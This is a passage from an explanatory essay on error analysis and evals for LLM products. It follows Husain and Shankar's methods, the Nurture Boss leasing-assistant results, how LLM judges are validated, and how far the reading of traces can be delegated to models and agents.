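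The other bias comes from how the team chose its traces. Suppose it reads 50 conversations in which the renter asked for a person and 50 random ones from the rest, and finds missed handovers in 30 of the first group and 3 of the second. Pooling them gives 33 percent, which is far too high if renters ask for a person in only a tenth of all conversations. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives a better estimate:

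(0.10 × 0.60) + (0.90 × 0.06) = 11.4 percent

This correction works only if the team sampled randomly within each group and knows how large the groups are. It doesn't work for a collection that somebody assembled for variety, or one that an AI agent built by searching for more examples of known failures. Husain and Shankar now recommend both methods for discovering failures, and they also tell teams to count the failures in each category at the end. Those counts describe only the collection, so the team still needs a separate random sample to estimate failure rates in production.

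### Finding the step that failed

For an agent, meaning an assistant that carries out a task in several steps, a category such as "wrong date" leaves open where the process broke down. Husain and Shankar recommend judging first whether the agent met the user's goal, and examining the steps only for the workflows that fail most often. They use a grid called a transition failure matrix. Each row is the last step that succeeded, each column is the first step that failed, and each cell counts the failed traces with that combination. Here is an invented grid for 20 failed tour bookings:

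| Last step that worked | Failed at calendar lookup | Failed at building rules | Failed at booking | Failed at reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Calendar lookup | – | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Building rules | – | – | 1 | 5 |

The largest cell shows six traces in which the calendar lookup worked but the booking then failed, so an engineer would start there. *AI Evals* gives the example of an agent that answers questions by querying a database. It failed 12 times between writing a query and running it, and twice between choosing a tool and planning a calendar action.

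The grid shows where a failure first became visible, which may be later than its cause. A query that fails when the agent runs it was often badly written in the step before, which "succeeded" only in that it produced a query. The counts also need denominators, because twelve failures in 600 attempts are less alarming than two in four. This stage of Husain's method comes closest to error analysis in Ng's sense.

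### The Nurture Boss results

Husain reports that three issues caused over 60 percent of all problems at Nurture Boss: conversation flow, failed handovers and rescheduling. The team had annotated dozens of conversations and found that the assistant mishandled most requests like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted the date failures into types, built tests for them and used those tests to measure the rise in correct date handling from 33 to 95 percent.

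Husain does not say how many date requests each percentage is based on, whether the team used the same requests both times, or how long the work took. The change is probably too large to be explained by small samples alone. Even if the first figure came from 4 successes in 12 requests and the second from 19 in 20, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 14 to 61 percent and 76 to 99 percent, which do not overlap.

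A bigger problem is that the team measured improvement with tests it had built from the failures it was fixing, so the assistant may do worse on phrasings the tests don't include. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from error analysis. An assistant that got two-thirds of such requests wrong would probably have drawn complaints eventually, and a team working from those complaints might have made the same fix.

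The 60 percent figure depends partly on how broad the categories were. "Conversation flow" covered both missing context and awkward responses, and Shankar said in *How to Master AI Evals* that the name could be more specific. Splitting the category would probably have lowered the top three's share. It would likely still be true that a few problems caused much of the trouble, and that finding was useful to the company. Its founder, Jacob Carter, found so many things to fix that he put off building evals.

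### Fix it, check it, judge it or watch it

Carter's experience fits Husain's advice that most categories shouldn't lead straight to an eval. For each one, the team chooses between fixing the problem now, checking for it with code, building an LLM judge and only watching it. For the leasing assistant, the choices might be:

| Category | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting symbols in a text | Fix now, then check with code | The instructions may not say to leave out formatting symbols, and code can find asterisks. |
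| Old tour not cancelled | Fix now, then check with code | The assistant needs a tool for moving tours, and code can find double bookings. |
| Lost context | Fix what is obvious, then recount | Joining texts that arrive together may remove many cases. |
| Wrong date | Check with code | Each test request has one correct date. |
| Did not hand over to a human | State the rule, then build a judge if failures persist | Deciding whether a renter needed a person takes judgment. |
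| Odd replies seen once | Watch | There are too few examples to define the failure. |

The date check is easy for stored test requests because the team can write down the right answer in advance. It is harder in live conversations, where something must first work out which date the renter meant.

Judges take the most work because they need many labelled examples and regular maintenance. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure category, ideally including at least 50 failures. If missed handovers occur in 12 percent of traces, a team would need to read more than 400 random traces to find 50 failures, so in practice it has to search for likely cases. Shankar said in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, that she usually ends up with four to seven judges. She reserves them for "pesky" failures that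 continue after she has described the right behaviour in the product's instructions.

A team can often reduce the need for a judge by dividing a category further. When Husain tried Anthropic's evaluation software on a leasing assistant, the software produced one evaluator for call transfers that covered four failures. The assistant could ask the caller for confirmation too often or not at all, speak between the caller's consent and the transfer, speak during or after the transfer, or mention its inner workings aloud. Husain thought only the confirmation failure needed a judge and that code could check the other three. With separate checks, the team would also know which rule the assistant had broken.

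Husain and Shankar's advice varies on whether a fixed problem still needs a test. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* tells teams to try to write a test case every time they fix an error, while on Lenny's Podcast Shankar treats this as optional because time is limited. It is sensible to decide by how much work the test takes. A code check for asterisks takes minutes to write and will catch the problem if a later change brings it back, but it is hard to justify building an LLM judge for a failure that has disappeared.

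### Whether to try a newer model first

Husain says a team shouldn't start by switching models without evidence. *AI Evals* quotes him asking, in one of his course's office hours, "Does error analysis suggest that your model is the problem?" He was responding to one complaint behind the 2025 backlash against evals, that all this work can seem wasteful when a newer model might remove many failures at once.

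A stronger model wouldn't fix several of the leasing assistant's failures. It can't move a tour without a tool for moving tours, or follow a handover policy that nobody has given it. It might well be better at counting weeks and remembering that a renter wants two bedrooms. Switching models can also break things that worked. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) uses Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as an example of why a team must retest a working prompt on a new model.

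Husain's reply is less convincing when trying another model is quick. Changing one setting and rerunning the same inputs may take less time than diagnosing 40 failures, and models improve fast enough that the experiment is often worthwhile. The team still needs to have read some traces to tell whether the new model is better for its product. It should rerun the 60 traces that passed as well as the 40 that failed, to catch new mistakes.

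Conversations are hard to rerun because a renter's later messages respond to what the old model wrote. *AI Evals* describes a partial solution called N-1 testing. The team supplies a real conversation up to the turn before the one it wants to test, and the system writes the next reply. If the new model gets the dates right but still misses handovers, the team learns which failures the old model caused.

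### How far to trust a judge

An LLM judge makes mistakes too, so the team has to compare its verdicts with an expert's labels. Husain and Shankar suggest putting 10 to 20 percent of the labelled examples in the judge's instructions and splitting the rest about equally between a set for improving the judge and a set for one final test. Without the final set, a team could adjust the judge until it did well on familiar examples and never learn that it does badly on new ones.

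Raw agreement with the expert is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 10 percent of traces contain a failure, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time but catches no failures. Husain calls agreement "the trap metric" for this reason. He and Shankar recommend separately measuring the share of real failures that the judge catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. *AI Evals* calls the first the true positive rate and the second the true negative rate. Their 2025 newsletter article uses the names the other way round, so describing the rates in words is safer.

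At Honeycomb, the judge of database queries agreed with Phillip Carter over 90 percent of the time after three rounds of revision. Agreement was a reasonable measure there because about half of the queries were failures, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with him only about 50 percent of the time. But the Honeycomb judge rated each query as good or bad overall, so its success only indirectly supports Husain and Shankar's current advice to build a separate judge for each kind of failure.

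Once a team knows both error rates, it can correct the judge's count. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of real failures, passes 95 percent of good outputs, and flags 12.5 percent of all outputs. The flagged outputs consist of 80 percent of the real failures and 5 percent of the good outputs. If *f* is the true failure rate, then 0.125 = 0.80*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*), which gives:

*f* = (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 10 percent

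In 1,000 outputs, the judge would flag 80 of the 100 real failures and 45 of the 900 good outputs. More than a third of its flags would be false alarms, even though both of its rates look good.

The corrected figure depends on how accurately the judge's error rates were measured. Husain and Shankar recommend 30 to 50 good outputs in the final test set. If the judge passed 38 of 40 good outputs, its measured rate would be 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 84 to 99 percent. The true failure rate would be about 14 percent at the top of that range, while at the bottom false alarms alone could account for every flag. To measure the rate of a rare failure reliably, a team therefore needs many more good outputs in its test set than Husain and Shankar suggest.

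The expert's notes from error analysis also need another review before they serve as labels. On Lenny's Podcast, Husain calls reusing them a "cheat code" that avoids labelling everything twice. But if the expert recorded only the first failure in each trace, a conversation with a wrong date followed by a missed handover won't be labelled for the missed handover. If a judge correctly flags it, that will look like a false alarm.

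## How much of the reading can be left to a model

Reading traces is slow and experts are expensive, so teams ask whether a language model could do the reading instead. On Lenny's Podcast in September 2025, Husain said the top misconception about evals is that an AI can simply do the evaluation. He and Shankar now give models a good deal of the work, but their rule in *AI Evals* is that a person should look at the data first and then use models to scale up what they have learned.

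### The division of labour

Husain and Shankar's advice on each task comes to this:

| Task | What a model may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| First open coding | Nothing | Read the traces and write the notes |
| Grouping the notes | Propose groups after the person has annotated 30 to 50 traces | Correct and approve the taxonomy |
| Applying agreed categories | Suggest which ones fit a new trace | Check the suggestions |
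| Finding patterns in the labels | Search for them, such as complaints that rise at busy hours | Check the results |
| Improving the product's instructions | Draft changes | Review them before adopting any |
| Labelling data to test an LLM judge | Draft labels at most | Check every label by hand |
| Finding root causes | Point out obvious ones | Investigate the rest |

A model's early guesses can bias the reviewer, which is one reason to keep models out of the first notes. A reviewer told to look for wrong dates may find many of them but miss a reply that tells the owner of a 70-pound dog that a building is "pet-friendly". This bias is plausible, but Husain and Shankar cite no experiment that measures it.

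They also argue that a model lacks the context needed to identify which distinctions matter. In their example, users keep complaining about "lag" and a model groups the complaints under "performance issues", so the team never notices how many people find the product slow. This is a good reason to check a model's groups, but people also create categories that are too broad, as the Nurture Boss team did with "conversation flow".

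The rule about test labels is easier to defend. Suppose the test data contains 50 real failures, and the model that labels it misses 10 of them. If the judge uses the same model and misses the same 10, it will appear to have caught 40 failures out of 40. It actually caught 40 out of 50, but only a person's labels would show that.

The advice on root causes is less consistent. Husain and Shankar say that only human review will catch a bug that occurs when users paste data from Excel. But they recommend using models to discover that slow responses mostly affect mobile users, which is a similar pattern. A model could probably find either pattern if the traces recorded the relevant detail. An agent that can run the product could also test the Excel theory by pasting in data from a spreadsheet.

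### How the advice changed

Husain and Shankar (2025) set out almost the same division of labour in the 31 July 2025 version of the FAQ, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, but gave different advice on how much to read. They told teams to review at least 100 traces. A model could help group the notes, but no agent chose the traces or suggested failures. The current FAQ lets an agent make suggestions after the first 30 traces, so the minimum number that teams must read without those suggestions has fallen by 70 percent in little more than a year.

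Husain's public statements in between were stricter. In his March 2026 talk, *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, he said that models can write the "plumbing" for evaluations but "cannot look at the data for you". His reason was criteria drift, which means that people don't know what they want until they see the outputs. By that reasoning, a better model wouldn't remove the limit, because people would still have to read the outputs to learn what they want. However, the slides for the talk appear to end this part with the words "Not Yet", which suggests that better models might remove it.

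In the same month he and Shankar released a set of skills, which are written instructions for a coding agent. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, complain that eval tools push teams to automate fully before looking at their data. An earlier skill for error analysis, which survives as a copy in Kortix's *error analysis*, gave the agent a modest role. The agent showed the user about 100 traces one at a time, and the user passed or failed each one. The agent could group the notes only after the user had reviewed 30 to 50 traces, and the review stopped when the last 20 traces showed no new type of failure.

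That skill did allow one kind of early suggestion. If users felt something was wrong but couldn't say what, the agent could offer common failure types, such as made-up facts or the wrong tone. This helps beginners but risks the bias that Husain and Shankar warn about.

### The error-discovery loop

The newer skill, error-discovery, gives the agent more to do. Husain introduced it in June in *Automating Error Analysis* (2026) as a way to remove much of the friction from reading while still building the taxonomy from human review. The instructions, in ai-evals-course's *error-discovery* (2026), tell the agent to study the dataset, build a page for reviewing it and select a varied sample. For example, the agent might cluster the traces on five features and take examples from each cluster. The skill is only for interactive sessions, so a team isn't supposed to run it unattended.

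The person then starts annotating. In a walkthrough by Shankar that *AI Evals* describes, the agent monitors the annotation file and updates the failure taxonomy after each new entry. It then looks for either similar cases or different failures to show next, and checks earlier traces for each new pattern. This borrows from active learning, a machine learning technique in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from for a person to label. The person accepts or rejects each suggestion, corrects the agent when it has misunderstood, and continues until saturation.

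Suppose a reviewer notes that the leasing assistant booked a tour for Friday but didn't cancel the one on Thursday. The agent adds a category for tours that the assistant failed to cancel and finds two more renters with double bookings. The reviewer accepts one and rejects the other, because that renter wanted to see two apartments. The rejection makes the category more precise, and the reviewer doesn't have to search for either case.

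The main weakness is that the reviewer can't see failures the agent never suggests, even though they can reject its bad suggestions. A failure that affects 3 percent of traces has a 40 percent chance of being absent from the first 30, if those are chosen at random. A pool of 100 would typically contain three examples, but an agent that looked only for failures like those already in the notes could miss all three. Searching for different failures helps, and so does reading some of the traces the agent left out. But a reviewer who reads 20 of those at random and finds no failures can only be fairly confident that fewer than about 14 percent of the left-out traces contain one.

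The loop also conflicts with Husain and Shankar's advice that reviewers annotate 30 traces before they see any suggestions. It updates the taxonomy as the person annotates, so a reviewer who watches the taxonomy grow sees the model's categories almost from the start. A team could use the loop and still follow the advice by hiding the taxonomy until the reviewer has annotated 30 traces. The agent's choice of what to show next would still influence the reviewer, though probably less than a list of named failures would.

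### What the tests found

Husain's consultancy, Parlance Labs, published the most direct test, *Do Automated Evals Work?*, in July 2026. The *AI Evals* index page on Husain's site says it compares automated eval results with people's labels on 100 traces. Husain links to it when he mentions automatic approaches that missed certain problems, so its results were presumably not very favourable to automation.

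A comparison of that size can roughly measure the share of failures a tool catches overall, but it provides little information about individual failure categories. If 40 of the 100 traces contained failures and a tool caught 30 of them, its catch rate would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 percent. If a category had only five examples and the tool caught four, the interval would be 38 to 96 percent.

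Husain and his colleague Isaac Flath livestreamed their trial of Anthropic's eval tool in September 2026. The tool first listed several possible failures and asked them to choose one to turn into an eval. It recommended the rules for transferring calls. They hadn't yet reviewed the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether this was a real problem or worth fixing first, but they accepted the recommendation because they thought a typical user would. This led to the overly broad call-transfer evaluator.

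Later the tool showed them totals for its labels and prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently. They couldn't answer without seeing the conversations. A team in a hurry might have said no, and the evaluator would have looked human-approved even though nobody had checked its labels.

But Husain reports that the tool was good at finding problems, including some that other automatic approaches had missed. The problems involved handovers to people, formatting and voice calls, among other things. He calls it the strongest performance he has seen from a tool that looks for issues in roughly a single pass, but he gives no count of the problems it found or missed, so this is only an impression. He also has a course and a rival set of skills to promote, which is a reason to discount his criticism of the tool more than his praise. He advised readers to hold off for now,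 and expected the tool to change soon because its author had promised to act on his comments.

### The case for leaving more to a model

The simplest argument for more automation is the cost of expert time. Suppose a lawyer who charges $200 an hour needs ten minutes to review each trace from a legal assistant. Reading 100 traces takes almost 17 hours and costs about $3,300, while reading 30 takes five hours and costs $1,000. A team that reviews 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, as Husain and Shankar suggest, would need roughly 220 to 430 hours of the lawyer's time a year. Many teams would read none instead, and an imperfect automatic review may well be better than that.

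A model can also read far more than any person. Suppose a failure affects one in 1,000 of a company's 10,000 conversations. A person who reads 100 of them at random will probably miss it. A model that reads them all, catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the conversations without the failure would flag about 505, five of them real. The expert would have to read about 100 flagged conversations to find each real case. That is tedious but ten times better than random reading, and a lower false alarm rate would improve it further. With a working pool of about 100 traces, Husain and Shankar don't make much use of this advantage.

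Vendors are already selling this kind of help. Datadog, a monitoring company, offers a preview of Bits Evals, which does the first pass of error analysis and proposes examples and evaluators for engineers to accept or decline. Husain and Shankar say a team should never delegate that first pass. Bits Evals also works from existing evals or customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it may miss problems that don't appear in either. Langfuse, which sells software for recording and evaluating traces, stays closer to Husain's method. In its guide, a coding agent groups annotations into a proposed taxonomy with definitions and counts, while the user makes the decisions that need domain knowledge. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, so they are evidence of what the products offer but not of how well they work.

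A team can also save an expert's time without handing the judgment to a model. In a June 2026 essay, *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, Husain describes a tool that reads an injured worker's medical records and writes an expert report, often fifty pages or longer. A doctor would be slow to grade the whole report, so Husain's redesign first shows the doctor the key facts and contradictions, with links to the source pages. The doctor resolves them before the tool writes anything. Doctors would need to do much of this checking anyway, and their corrections can become data for evals. This won't suit every product, but it could substantially reduce the ten minutes the lawyer spends.

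The argument that models can do more of the reading as they improve is harder to assess. Husain's September trial suggests that they are getting better at finding failures, but Husain and Shankar acknowledge in *AI Evals* that research has shown models can be biased when they evaluate their own outputs. A model might therefore be too lenient when it reviews a product built on the same model.

Husain and Shankar consider it usually fine to use the same model to run the product and judge its output when the judge has a narrow task, because the team checks the judge's verdicts against human labels. That check isn't possible during the first reading, when there are no labels yet.

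### Spotting failures and deciding what counts as one

Teams can test whether a model can spot failures by trying it on their own traces. Many failures need little knowledge of the product to notice. In *AI Evals*, Husain says he often finds problems in specialised fields where he is an outsider. His examples include a text-message assistant that gets confused when people split a thought across several short messages, and one that doesn't ask a follow-up question when a request is obviously vague. If an outsider can notice these, a good model probably can too. A model given the building's pet policy should also be able to catch the mistake about the dog.

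Deciding what the product's owners should count as failure is different, because the traces don't settle it. A leasing company, for example, has to choose whether its assistant should hand over to a person the first time a renter asks or try once more to help. An immediate handover takes staff time, and a second attempt annoys some renters, so the company has to decide how much annoyance to accept to save an hour of work. A model could learn to predict the expert's verdicts from past notes, perhaps very accurately, but it would keep applying the old standard after the expert changed their mind. Husain and Shankar similarly write that even with perfect models, a team would still need to verify that it was solving the right problem.

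This supports Husain's view that somebody at the company has to read traces, but it doesn't establish how many. If the purpose of reading is to help experts discover what they want, they might learn as much from 20 well-chosen traces as from 100 random ones. It also doesn't establish that a person must read the traces before a model does. A team could have a model search every conversation for failures that any attentive outsider would recognise, and withhold the results from its expert until the expert has read a first batch unaided. The team would then benefit from the model's speed without exposing the expert to its guesses too early.
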